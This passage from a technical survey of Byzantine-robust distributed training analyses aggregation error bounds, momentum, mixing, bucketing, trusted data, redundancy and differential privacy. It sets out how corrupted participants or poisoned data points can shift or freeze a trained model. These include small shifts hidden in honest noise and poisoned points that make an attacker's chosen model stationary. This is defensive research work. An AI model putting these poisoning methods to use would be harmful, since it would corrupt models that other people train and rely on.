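If everyone is honest, the average gradient is μθ − 0.129σ, so the best model is θ = 0.129σ/μ. With corruption, the best model is θ = 0. In both cases the server receives about 17 low values per round, so its final model is at least 0.065σ/μ from one of the two best models.

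For a single round, this is the earlier argument for inputs of bounded variance. The new point is that extra rounds don't help. There only need to be enough corrupted participants to copy the low values in every round. The proof requires at least 4(1 + ln T) of them over T rounds, so 100 are enough for more than 20 billion rounds.

A server that records who sent each value could tell the scenarios apart. Over 100 rounds, about 814 different participants would send at least one low value if everyone were honest, but at most 100 would if the low values came from corruption. This would fail if the attacker could corrupt a different group in each round, and the lower bound would then apply to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new names.

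The theorem proves that these attacks leave an excess loss of order εσ²/μ, where ε is the corrupted share and μ is the curvature of the loss. This excess is finite for any given μ and grows without limit only as the loss becomes flatter, so the result is milder than the divergence described in the paper's abstract.

### How momentum shrinks honest noise

A participant that uses momentum combines the vector it sent in the previous round, m(t − 1), with its latest gradient, g(t):

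m(t) = β · m(t − 1) + (1 − β) · g(t).

The number β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly old gradients fade. Written out, the participant sends

m(t) = (1 − β) · [g(t) + β · g(t − 1) + β² · g(t − 2) + …].

The weights add up to one, so a gradient that stays the same passes through unchanged. If each gradient also contains independent noise of variance σ², the variance of the noise in m(t) is

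(1 − β)² · σ² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β).

| β | Variance of the noise | Standard deviation of the noise | Average age of the gradients, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | σ | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.053σ² | 0.23σ | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0050σ² | 0.071σ | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.00050σ² | 0.022σ | 999 |

A shift of 0.3σ is hard to see among single gradients, but with momentum at β = 0.99 it is more than four standard deviations of the honest noise. Corrupted participants don't have to follow the formula, but the honest vectors are now so close together that a robust rule allows only a small error.

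With momentum, the server also receives different values in the two scenarios above. Suppose β = 0.99 and the model barely moves. If everyone is honest, nearly all the values the server receives are close to μθ − 0.129σ, and so is their median. If the low values come from corruption, the 900 honest participants all send exactly μθ, so the median is μθ whatever the others send.

The drawback is that the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a larger β brings the honest vectors closer together but moves their average further from the current gradient. Their proof balances the two effects by setting β = √(1 − 24γL), where L is the largest curvature of the loss. For β = 0.99, the learning rate γ must then be about 0.0008/L, less than a thousandth of the 1/L that gradient descent can use when the gradients have no noise.

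With momentum, the error can shrink towards zero as training continues, provided that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of order

σ · √((1/n + ε)/T).

With 100 participants, ten of them corrupted, 1/n + ε is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so the same guarantee takes about 11 times as many rounds as it would without corruption. The proof for centred clipping holds when up to ten per cent of participants are corrupted. Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the convergence result to any corrupted share below one half, and to the medians, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum.

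In more than 1,500 experiments on image classification, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that momentum and a robust rule work best together. With five corrupted participants out of 15 or 25 and a momentum coefficient of β = 0.99, training with the rules covered by their theorem was nearly as accurate as training without an attack. Without momentum, an attack with small hidden shifts could ruin training under the same rules. Momentum wasn't enough to protect training under a rule outside the theorem that selects gradients by their length. With centred clipping, β = 0.99 improved results against hidden shifts but made them much worse against false labels.

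### What momentum cannot remove

Even when participants compute the momentum themselves, the error floor from heterogeneity remains. If the server instead averages the outputs of a robust rule, any bias shared by all the outputs remains too. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, nevertheless apply momentum at the server so that devices that join only occasionally don't have to store anything between rounds. They also argue that the momentum vectors of participants with different data drift apart, which makes robust aggregation harder.

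Xu and colleagues' method converged faster than most alternatives in experiments, but their analysis shows that momentum at the server cannot lower the error floor set by the aggregation rule. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ, their bound keeps a term of order κ(σ² + G²), where G² measures the differences between participants' data. Momentum at the participants would remove the σ² part. The experiments tested reversed gradients, false labels and mimicry, but no attack that hides small shifts in the noise, so they don't show how well the method resists the accumulation of such shifts.

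Momentum with a fixed β also doesn't stop the error bound from growing like √d, where d is the number of parameters. In the earlier example with 100 participants and a billion parameters, ten corrupted participants who imitated honest ones could force an error of about 1,050. With β = 0.99 and a nearly stationary model, this bound falls by a factor of 14, to about 75.

### How poisoned data can hold a model in place

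An attacker can control the trained model even when the set of honest gradients is fixed, with no fresh noise. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies a server that applies a robust rule to the gradients of individual data points, H honest and P poisoned. The theorem covers linear and logistic regression with either the geometric median or the clipped mean, which shortens any gradient longer than Δ to length Δ and then averages the results. If the model has at least 169H²/P² parameters and H is large enough, poisoned data can make any chosen model a stationary point, where the aggregated gradient is zero and gradient descent stops.

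In linear regression, a model θ predicts θ·x for a data point with features x and label y. The gradient is (θ·x − y)x, so it points along x or directly away from it. Suppose the attacker wants the server to learn the model θ*. When the server uses the geometric median, the attacker can, without seeing any honest data, draw features from the same distribution as the honest ones and give each point the label θ*·x. The model θ* fits these points perfectly, so their gradients at θ* are all zero.

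The geometric median of the gradients at θ* is also zero if ‖S‖ is at most P, where S is the sum of the unit vectors in the directions of the honest gradients and P is the number of poisoned ones. Moving the output a tiny distance s away from zero reduces its total distance to the honest gradients by at most s‖S‖ and increases its total distance to the poisoned ones by sP.

High dimension keeps S short. The theorem assumes that the honest features are isotropic, meaning that no direction is more likely than any other. A random unit vector in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, and its component along that direction has an average size of about 0.8/√d, or 0.0006 with 1.69 million parameters. Each honest gradient therefore contributes very little towards the correct update, while a poisoned gradient can contribute its full length of one, so a single poisoned point can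 offset about 1,600 honest ones.

Hoang's proof uses a looser bound of 12/√d for the length of the average honest unit vector, which gives 12H/√d for H points. The actual sum also varies by chance. With probability at least 1 − 2/d, it differs from its expected value by at most 56√(2H ln d), which is no more than H/√d when H is at least 6,272 · d · ln d. Together, these bounds give

‖S‖ ≤ 13H/√d.

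This is at most P when d ≥ 169H²/P². The same argument works for the clipped mean in linear regression, except that the poisoned gradients must point against the sum of the clipped honest gradients instead of being zero. The attacker must therefore know or estimate that sum.

Momentum gives no protection here. At θ*, each data point has the same gradient in every round, so averaging over rounds changes nothing.

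### How much data the theorem requires

With one poisoned point per 100 honest ones, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models above this size are highly insecure when they train on data from the web. However, the theorem requires H ≥ 6,272 · d · ln d, a condition most training sets don't meet.

| Parameters d | Honest data points required | Poisoned points per 100 honest ones |
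|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 45 million | 41 |
| 1.69 million | 152 billion | 1 |
| 1 billion | 130 trillion | 0.04 |

For smaller data sets, Hoang gives a variant that needs P ≥ 728√(H ln d) poisoned points, though the terms in the proof add up to a constant of about 1,030 rather than 728. With either constant, the variant requires more poisoned points than honest ones when there are a million honest points and 1.69 million parameters.

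A simpler calculation, which the paper doesn't use, shows that the attack needs far less data than the theorem requires. The squared length of S is the sum of the inner products between all pairs of honest unit vectors. Each of the H vectors has an inner product of one with itself. Two different vectors are independent, so their inner product averages at most 0.8²/d, or 0.64/d. Therefore

average of ‖S‖² ≤ H + 0.64H²/d.

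With a million honest points, 10,000 poisoned ones and 1.69 million parameters, the average squared length of S is about 1.4 million, corresponding to a length of about 1,200. S is longer than P = 10,000 only if its squared length is more than 70 times its average, which by Markov's inequality has a probability below 1.5 per cent. The attack on the geometric median therefore makes θ* stationary at least 98 per cent of the time, with about 150,000 times less honest data than the theorem requires. When data are plentiful, about 6,400 parameters are enough for the average squared length to fall below P².

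The same calculation applies to distributed training, where each participant sends one gradient averaged over m data points. Hoang conjectures that the threshold is then of order m · H²/P², with H and P now counting participants, but leaves this unproved because bounding the random variation is harder. An averaged gradient lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by the participant's own features. A unit vector in a random space of this kind has an average component of at most √(m/d) along any fixed direction, so

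average of ‖S‖² ≤ H + H²m/d.

For 1,000 honest participants with 10,000 data points each, 100 corrupted participants and a billion parameters, this is 1,010, so the probability that ‖S‖ exceeds 100 is at most about ten per cent. This confirms the conjectured scaling for the geometric median and isotropic features, as long as P is also well above √H.

### What the theorem leaves open

A stationary point matters only if training reaches it. In linear regression with exact honest labels, the correct model is also a stationary point of the geometric median, because all H honest gradients are zero there and outnumber the poisoned ones. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two models training would reach. The outcome is less uncertain for the clipped mean, because clipping each gradient has the same effect as replacing the loss with another convex one, so every stationary point is a global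 minimum of the new loss.

The theorem's claim about logistic regression with the clipped mean is too strong. Hoang relies on a lemma that a suitable data point can produce any gradient g. This is true in linear regression, where a point with features x = g and label θ·g − 1 has gradient g. In logistic regression, the label y is 0 or 1 and the gradient is (s(z) − y)x, where z = θ·x and s is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The inner product of this gradient with θ is (s(z) − y)z, which never falls below about −0.28. For example, with a single parameter θ = 10, no data point has the gradient −1. The poisoned points therefore cannot cancel the clipped honest gradients if the target model lies far enough in a wrong direction. The result for the geometric median still holds, because only the directions of the poisoned gradients matter there.

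When honest data are plentiful, as the theorem requires, Hoang is too pessimistic in suggesting that defence may be hopeless for any reasonable aggregation rule in high dimension. If honest labels are exact, the correct linear model fits all H honest points. Any other model fits at most d − 1 of them, plus the P poisoned ones. The correct model therefore fits more points than any other whenever H is at least P + d, although finding it may take too long.

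Spectral filtering is a faster way to avoid this problem. Suppose the features are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and let r be the distance between the current model and the correct one. The true gradient then has length r. The gradients of individual points have a total variance of (d + 1)r², but their variance along any single direction is at most 2r². With one poisoned point per 100 honest ones and a threshold of nine times the honest variance, the filter's error bound from earlier is about 0.57r. The error is therefore shorter than the true gradient and cannot cancel it, so training can keep moving towards the correct model. This fails when there are more parameters than honest data points, because even clean data no longer determine the model.

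Real features do not vary equally in all directions either. If they vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, k replaces d in the theorem. For neural networks, Hoang expects a similar threshold, multiplied by the number of outputs, but offers only an informal argument. Neural network gradients do not point equally in all directions, and bad data may be unable to produce every gradient.

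### Training with fewer features

If extra parameters give the attacker more ways to do harm, removing some should make training safer. Hoang tested this on artificial data with 5,000 honest points. The full data had 5,000 features for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression, with the most informative features first. Hoang trained models on only the first few features, then on progressively more. The poisoned gradients pushed the model directly away from the correct one, with a multiplier of 1,000.

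As the models gained features, the error first fell, then rose until it was higher than with no training. The best number of features was smaller when more inputs were poisoned. For linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned inputs among 5,002 caused severe damage. With these numbers, the threshold 169H²/P² is more than a billion parameters, but the model had at most 5,000.

These experiments don't test the theorem directly, since Hoang used the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which the theorem doesn't cover. Adding features while keeping 5,000 data points also makes the loss flatter. In linear regression with d Gaussian features and H honest data points, the smallest curvature μ of the average honest loss is about (1 − √(d/H))², which is 0.47 with 500 features and 0.0026 with 4,500. A lasting gradient error b can displace the model by b/μ, so the same error can move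 it about 180 times as far in the flattest direction. Part of the harm may therefore come from having too little data per parameter. In logistic regression, the models overfitted even without poisoning. An experiment that increased the data along with the features could separate the two effects.

Hoang found the same pattern with images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. A fixed random transformation turned the 784 pixels of each image into a chosen number of features. Hoang then used the trimmed mean to train a linear classifier, with ten parameters per feature, on batches of 1,000 images. As the number of features grew, the loss on new images first fell and then rose, and large models did very badly although at most one per cent of the inputs were poisoned. The mildest case Hoang describes had 60 poisoned inputs for 60,000 training images, or one per batch.

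Hoang measured these results by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a large increase doesn't necessarily mean an equally large loss of accuracy. The random features also stayed fixed during training, so the experiments don't show whether a neural network that learns its own features would be equally vulnerable.

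## What do these limits imply for the design of distributed training?

To get below the error floor, a designer must reduce the differences between honest inputs or give the server information besides the vectors it receives. Only such information can let a system exceed the one-half limit. Privacy makes the problem harder, because the noise added to protect participants' data also hides attacks.

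### Mixing each input with its neighbours

Nearest-neighbour mixing averages each input with its nearest neighbours before aggregation. In an example with the vectors A = (1, 1), B = (2, 1), C = (1, 3), D = (4, 3) and E = (100, 100), each input is averaged with its three nearest neighbours. A, B, C and D are one another's nearest neighbours, so all four become (2, 2), the average of the honest inputs. E becomes the average of B, C, D and itself, (26.75, 26.75). Four of the five inputs are now identical, so the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians return (2, 2).

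A milder corrupted input can be included among the neighbours. If E is (0, 0), mixing moves A, B and E to (1, 1.25) and C and D to (2, 2). This lowers the error of the coordinate-wise median from 1.41 to 1.25 but raises that of the trimmed mean from 0.75 to 0.83.

Mixing works because any two groups of n − f inputs share at least n − 2f members, so the averages of two honest participants can differ only through the other f or fewer members of each group. A corrupted input can enter an honest participant's group only if it is at least as close to that participant's input as some honest input it displaces. *Fixing by Mixing* derives the earlier guarantee from these two facts. The guarantee's coefficient is of order f/n whenever the rule applied after mixing has a moderate κ. But mixing followed by a median is also an aggregation rule, so the floor of f/(n − 2f) still applies.

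The server has to compare every pair of vectors, which takes about n²d operations, as many as a spectral filter needs for its inner products. With 100,000 participants and a billion parameters, this takes 12 days on the machine assumed earlier. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues use short random projections to find approximate neighbours, and report that the server needs on the order of n³ log n operations. For 100,000 participants, that would take about 20 minutes on the same machine if the constant is 1. The formula cannot include all the server's work, because for 100 participants it gives about five million operations, while the server receives 100 billion numbers.

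### Averaging in random buckets

Bucketing, an earlier method by Karimireddy and colleagues, takes little more computation than a plain mean. The server shuffles the inputs, divides them into buckets of s inputs each, averages each bucket and passes the averages to the aggregation rule.

In the earlier example with 50 honest inputs at −1, 50 at 1 and one corrupted input at 1, the median returned 1 instead of 0. With buckets of two, about half the buckets pair a 1 with a −1 and average to 0. The rest split almost evenly between 1 and −1, so the median is 0 in practically every shuffle.

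On average, bucketing inputs in groups of s divides the variance of the honest inputs by s, but it can multiply the corrupted share by s. With 10 corrupted inputs among 100, buckets of four leave 25 averages, of which up to 10 are corrupted. Buckets of five leave 20 averages, of which half may be corrupted, and no rule is robust when half of its inputs are corrupted.

*Fixing by Mixing* points out that an unlucky shuffle can group similar inputs together and leave the variance as high as before. Attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. Random shuffling also does not reduce the lower bound on the error, because the expected squared error over all shuffles is at least the squared error of the average output, which is itself a fixed function of the inputs and subject to the same bound.

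Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their two tests on participants with different data, using buckets of two.

| Rule, accuracy in per cent | No corruption | No corruption, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

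*Fixing by Mixing* compares both methods in a harder test. Four of 17 participants were corrupted, and the honest ones held very different mixtures of handwritten digits. The next table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Guessing would score about 10 per cent, and training without corruption reached 98 per cent.

| Rule, accuracy in per cent | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
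|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

The two results for bucketing are identical because buckets of two turn 17 inputs into nine averages, and trimming four values from each end leaves only the median.

Mixing gave the best worst-case accuracy with every rule, but it did not help against every attack. Under an attack that hides small shifts within the spread of honest inputs, the geometric median reached 92.0 per cent alone and 81.3 per cent with mixing. The figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in 800 training steps. Finding that point requires clean test data, so a server without such data might end up with a worse model.

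### Larger batches and clipped gradients

Unlike mixing, larger batches lower the floor itself. If each honest gradient averages b examples, the total variance of the honest inputs is about

σ²/b + G²,

where σ² is the sampling noise of one example and G² measures lasting differences between participants' data. With σ² = 100 and G² = 1, the variance falls from 101 for single examples to 2 for batches of 100. Batches of 10,000 only bring it down to 1.01, although they take 100 times as much computation. Karimireddy and colleagues observe the same pattern: larger batches easily repair the median's failure when participants have similar data, but not when each holds different classes. Neither larger batches nor momentum raises the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²).

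To reduce G², the designer has to change who holds which data. In a data centre or a volunteer computing project, the server may hold the whole training set and can give every participant a random sample. It can't do this with private records on phones or in hospitals.

Larger batches also help less when extreme gradients are common. Tao and colleagues study noise so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, so a guarantee based on the variance σ² is useless. In their tests on CIFAR-10 images, three rules with mixing lost 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under heavy-tailed noise. To address this, they clip the gradients or the momentum and give each update a fixed length.

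They prove that training then reaches the usual error floor caused by heterogeneity with high probability, but it may take much longer. If the noise has finite moments only up to order q, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks like T^(−(q − 1)/(3q − 2)) over T rounds. Halving that part takes 16 times as many rounds for q = 2 and 256 times as many for q = 1.2.

Compressing the gradients increases their variance, which is the opposite of what larger batches do. If each participant sends a random 1 per cent of its gradient's coordinates, scaled up by 100, the added variance can be 99 times the squared length of the gradient. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, limit the damage by having every participant send the same coordinates and applying momentum at the server.

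### How many corrupted inputs should the server prepare for?

The trimmed mean, Krum and mixing all require the server to prepare for some number of Byzantine clients, f̂, but the actual number, f, is rarely known. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, calculated how much harm a wrong estimate does.

Underestimating how many inputs are corrupted can make the error arbitrarily large, because an aggregation rule such as the trimmed mean then keeps some of the corrupted values. Chen and colleagues construct simple losses on which such an underestimate makes training diverge from any starting point and at any constant learning rate.

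Guessing too high has a bounded cost. In the earlier example of zeros and ones, a rule prepared for f̂ corrupted inputs has to return 0 when f̂ of the inputs are 1. But if only f inputs are actually corrupted, all the ones may be honest, along with n − f − f̂ of the zeros. The honest average is then f̂/(n − f), and dividing its square by the honest variance gives

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

When f̂ = f, this is the known lower bound of f/(n − 2f). Krum with mixing, both set to f̂, has a coefficient of at most 84 times the bound, so the bound is tight to within that factor. The next table lists the bound for 20 participants.

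| Actual number f | Prepared for 2 | Prepared for 5 | Prepared for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 5 | can be unbounded | 0.50 | 1.5 |

The first row shows how much error protection can add even when nobody attacks. The same bound holds for training, where a squared gradient norm of f̂G²/(n − f − f̂) can remain. In the proof, even the corrupted participants follow the procedure. The error arises because the rule follows the majority and ignores f̂ participants with different data, since they could be corrupted.

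Both medians work without a value for f̂, but they tolerate any number of corrupted inputs below half the total, so the bound applies to them with the largest possible f̂, as in the last column. A server can't avoid the bound by estimating f from the vectors either, because it receives the same zeros and ones whether or not the ones are corrupted.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants. The corrupted ones sent random noise, which is a mild attack.

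| Prepared for f̂ | No corruption, similar data | No corruption, very different data | Four corrupted, similar data | Four corrupted, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

When participants had similar data, underestimating the number of corrupted participants by one reduced accuracy by 50 percentage points, while overestimating it by three reduced accuracy by less than two. A designer should therefore guess high when the data are similar. When the data were very different, preparing for seven corrupted participants reduced accuracy by 22 points if there were none, so it helps to reduce heterogeneity first.

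### Trusted data and lists of candidates

The two-scenario argument works only if the server has the same information in both scenarios, and clean data can give it different information in each. In the earlier example with five inputs at 0 and five at L, a gradient that the server computes from clean data will probably lie close to the honest group, so the server can identify that group if L is large enough. The same reasoning works when 80 per cent of the participants are corrupted.

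Training could use only clean data and ignore the participants, but a small clean dataset gives a noisy gradient. With N clean examples and noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates, the error is about σ√(d/N). For a million parameters and 10,000 examples, the error is about 10σ.

Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use the clean gradient only where the participants' vectors are unreliable. They call the task semi-verified mean estimation, a problem that Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant introduced in 2017. The procedure is:

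1. Find the p directions in which the received vectors vary most.
2. While the variance in all p directions exceeds a threshold, remove vectors that stand out in these directions, as a spectral filter would.
3. Take the output's components along the final p directions from the clean gradient, and all other components from the average of the remaining vectors.

The clean gradient then adds noise in only p directions. The proof requires p > 8/h, where h is the honest share of participants, so 41 directions are enough for h = 0.2. With 10,000 clean examples, the theorem implies that noise in those directions adds at most about 0.11σ to the error, compared with 10σ for using the clean gradient alone.

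With enough participants, the total error is of order

(σ/√h) · (1/√N + 1/√m),

where m is the number of examples per participant. This formula assumes that the attacker takes over participants at random. If it can choose them after seeing their gradients, 1/√m becomes 1/√(hm). Liu and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for small clean data sets, so trusted data removes the one-half limit but leaves an error floor.

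The method is still limited for large models, because its error doesn't depend on d only if the number of participants is at least on the order of d/h, which is five billion for a billion parameters and h = 0.2. The method also assumes that all participants and the server draw data from the same distribution. If honest participants have different data, a clean sample from one hospital doesn't show whether another hospital's unusual gradient is false. The attacker must also not know the clean data.

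Liu and colleagues tested the method with 500 participants, 400 of them corrupted, and 50 clean examples. On linear regression, it matched two earlier methods that use clean data when there were 20 parameters and beat them when there were 50 or 100. It also beat them on handwritten digits. These tests do not meet the theorem's conditions, since they used p = 5 when the theorem requires p > 40, and the digit classifier had about 25,000 parameters. The only attacks tested were random noise and reversed gradients.

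Another way to handle corruption of half or more of the inputs is list-decodable estimation, which returns a list of possible answers. For the inputs at 0 and L, the list would contain both values. The two-scenario argument no longer applies, because the same list contains the correct answer in both scenarios. If only a share h of the inputs is honest, the attacker can make the inputs form about 1/h groups of equal size, so the list needs about 1/h entries.

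Liu and colleagues cite an efficient method from 2021 that produces a list whose length is of this order. At least one entry is within order σ/√h of the true mean when the honest variance is at most σ² in every direction. Training still needs a single update, so the server has to choose from the list, for example by using clean data. Liu and colleagues report that their direct method needs fewer clean examples than producing a list and choosing from it.

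### Repeating the computation

When the server owns the data, it can give the same batch to several participants. Honest participants should then return the same gradient, so their spread is zero and a majority vote recovers it exactly. With 2f + 1 copies of each batch, honest copies always outnumber corrupted ones. Karimireddy and colleagues list Draco, a 2018 scheme based on redundant gradients, among the methods that overcome heterogeneity in this setting.

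With 100 participants, 10 of them corrupted, full protection requires 21 participants to process each batch, which leaves enough for only four different batches per round. Random groups of five allow 20 batches, and only about one group in 150 has a corrupted majority. The server can then apply a robust rule to the 20 results. Voting within groups reduces the corrupted share of inputs to that rule from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent on average, whereas bucketing with groups of five could raise it to 50 per cent.

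A vote still fails if most participants in a group are corrupted and send the same false answer. The server can tolerate a corrupted majority by recomputing some gradients itself. If it checks a random 1 per cent of gradients and bans anyone caught sending a false one, a participant has a 5 per cent chance of sending 300 false gradients without being caught. The two-scenario argument no longer applies because the server knows the correct answer for the gradients it checks.

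Both methods must tolerate small rounding differences, because different processors can return slightly different results, and an attacker can make small shifts that stay within that tolerance. They also check only that a participant computed the gradient correctly. If the training data are already poisoned, every honest participant returns the same harmful gradient.

### Privacy brings dimension back

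Participants may want to hide their data from the server and from one another. Differential privacy, a common standard, limits how much any one data point can affect what others see. Changing one data point can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^τ times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller privacy budget τ, usually written ε, means stronger privacy.

Allouah and colleagues study the case where the server follows the rules but may try to learn private data. Each participant shortens the gradient of every example to at most C and averages them over a batch. It then adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate before sending anything. For long training runs, the standard deviation of this noise is of order

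C · √(T log(1/δ)) / (mτ),

where T is the number of rounds and m is the number of examples per participant. With C = 1, T = 1,000, m = 10,000, τ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.012. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector is about 12 units long, while the gradient is at most one unit long. Any corrupted vector of similar length can pass for an honest one.

Momentum can't average this noise away as it normally would, because each round reveals a little more about the data. The variance of the noise therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more rounds.

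Allouah and colleagues also prove that any private and robust algorithm can have an excess loss of at least the order of

d/(nτ²m²) + f/(nτ²m²) + fG²/n,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy, and it grows with the number of parameters even when nobody attacks. The last is the error floor from heterogeneity. The middle term arises only when an algorithm has to be both private and robust. The proof covers only very strict privacy: for 100 participants with 10,000 examples each, τ must be below about 0.006.

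The middle term comes from a case in which f participants' data sets contain only −1, all but one of the others contain only 1, and the remaining participant has private data. An algorithm that is accurate for every possible honest group would also accurately estimate this participant's average, but privacy limits how accurate that estimate can be.

A server can achieve the middle term, which doesn't contain d, by using a rule whose error depends on the largest directional variance. Under the trimmed mean's guarantee, which depends on total variance, the term becomes df/(nτ²m²). With ten corrupted participants, that is ten times the error from privacy alone.

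Allouah and colleagues achieve the bound with a rule that examines every group of n − f inputs and averages the group with the smallest directional variance. With 100 participants, 10 of them corrupted, there are 17 trillion such groups. The Covariance-Agnostic Filter described earlier has a guarantee of the same order without examining every group.

A server could also aggregate the exact gradients and add noise only to the result, so that the noise could not hide attacks, but participants would then have to trust it with their gradients. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trusted server with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets participants compute a result together without revealing their inputs. Small committees find the coordinate-wise median by repeatedly counting how many values lie below a threshold, adding noise to the count,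 and halving the range that could contain the median. A corrupted participant can change each count by at most one.

Their protocol tolerates corruption of fewer than a quarter of participants, and their experiments go up to a million participants. But to protect a participant's whole vector, the server-free protocol must divide one privacy budget among all d coordinates, so the noise in each count grows like √d. For a million parameters, 11 halvings and a privacy parameter of 1 in the paper's units, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2,300. That error is small in a count of a million participants but would make a count of 100 meaningless.

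### The choices compared

| Design choice | Limit it eases | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | Gap between common rules and the floor | About n²d operations | The floor f/(n − 2f) and the one-half limit |
| Bucketing | The same gap, on average | Corrupted share up to s times as large | The floor, and unlucky shuffles |
| Larger batches or momentum | Error from sampling noise | More computation, or older gradients | Error from heterogeneity and the limit 1/(2 + B²) |
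| Spectral filtering | Growth of the error with √d | More computation than a plain mean | Little gain with few participants |
| Preparing for more corrupted inputs | Unbounded error after too low a guess | Higher error, even without an attack | The one-half limit |
| Small trusted data set | The one-half limit | Clean, representative data that the attacker doesn't know | An error floor, and the need for many participants |
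| List of candidates | The one-half limit | Information to choose the right one | An error of order σ/√h |
| Repeated computation with a vote | Error from honest disagreement | Several copies of each gradient | Corrupted majorities and poisoned data |
| Checks by the server | The one-half limit | Extra computation and access to the data | Small hidden shifts and poisoned data |
| Privacy noise after aggregation | Noise that hides corrupted inputs | A trusted server or secure computation | A privacy cost that grows with d |
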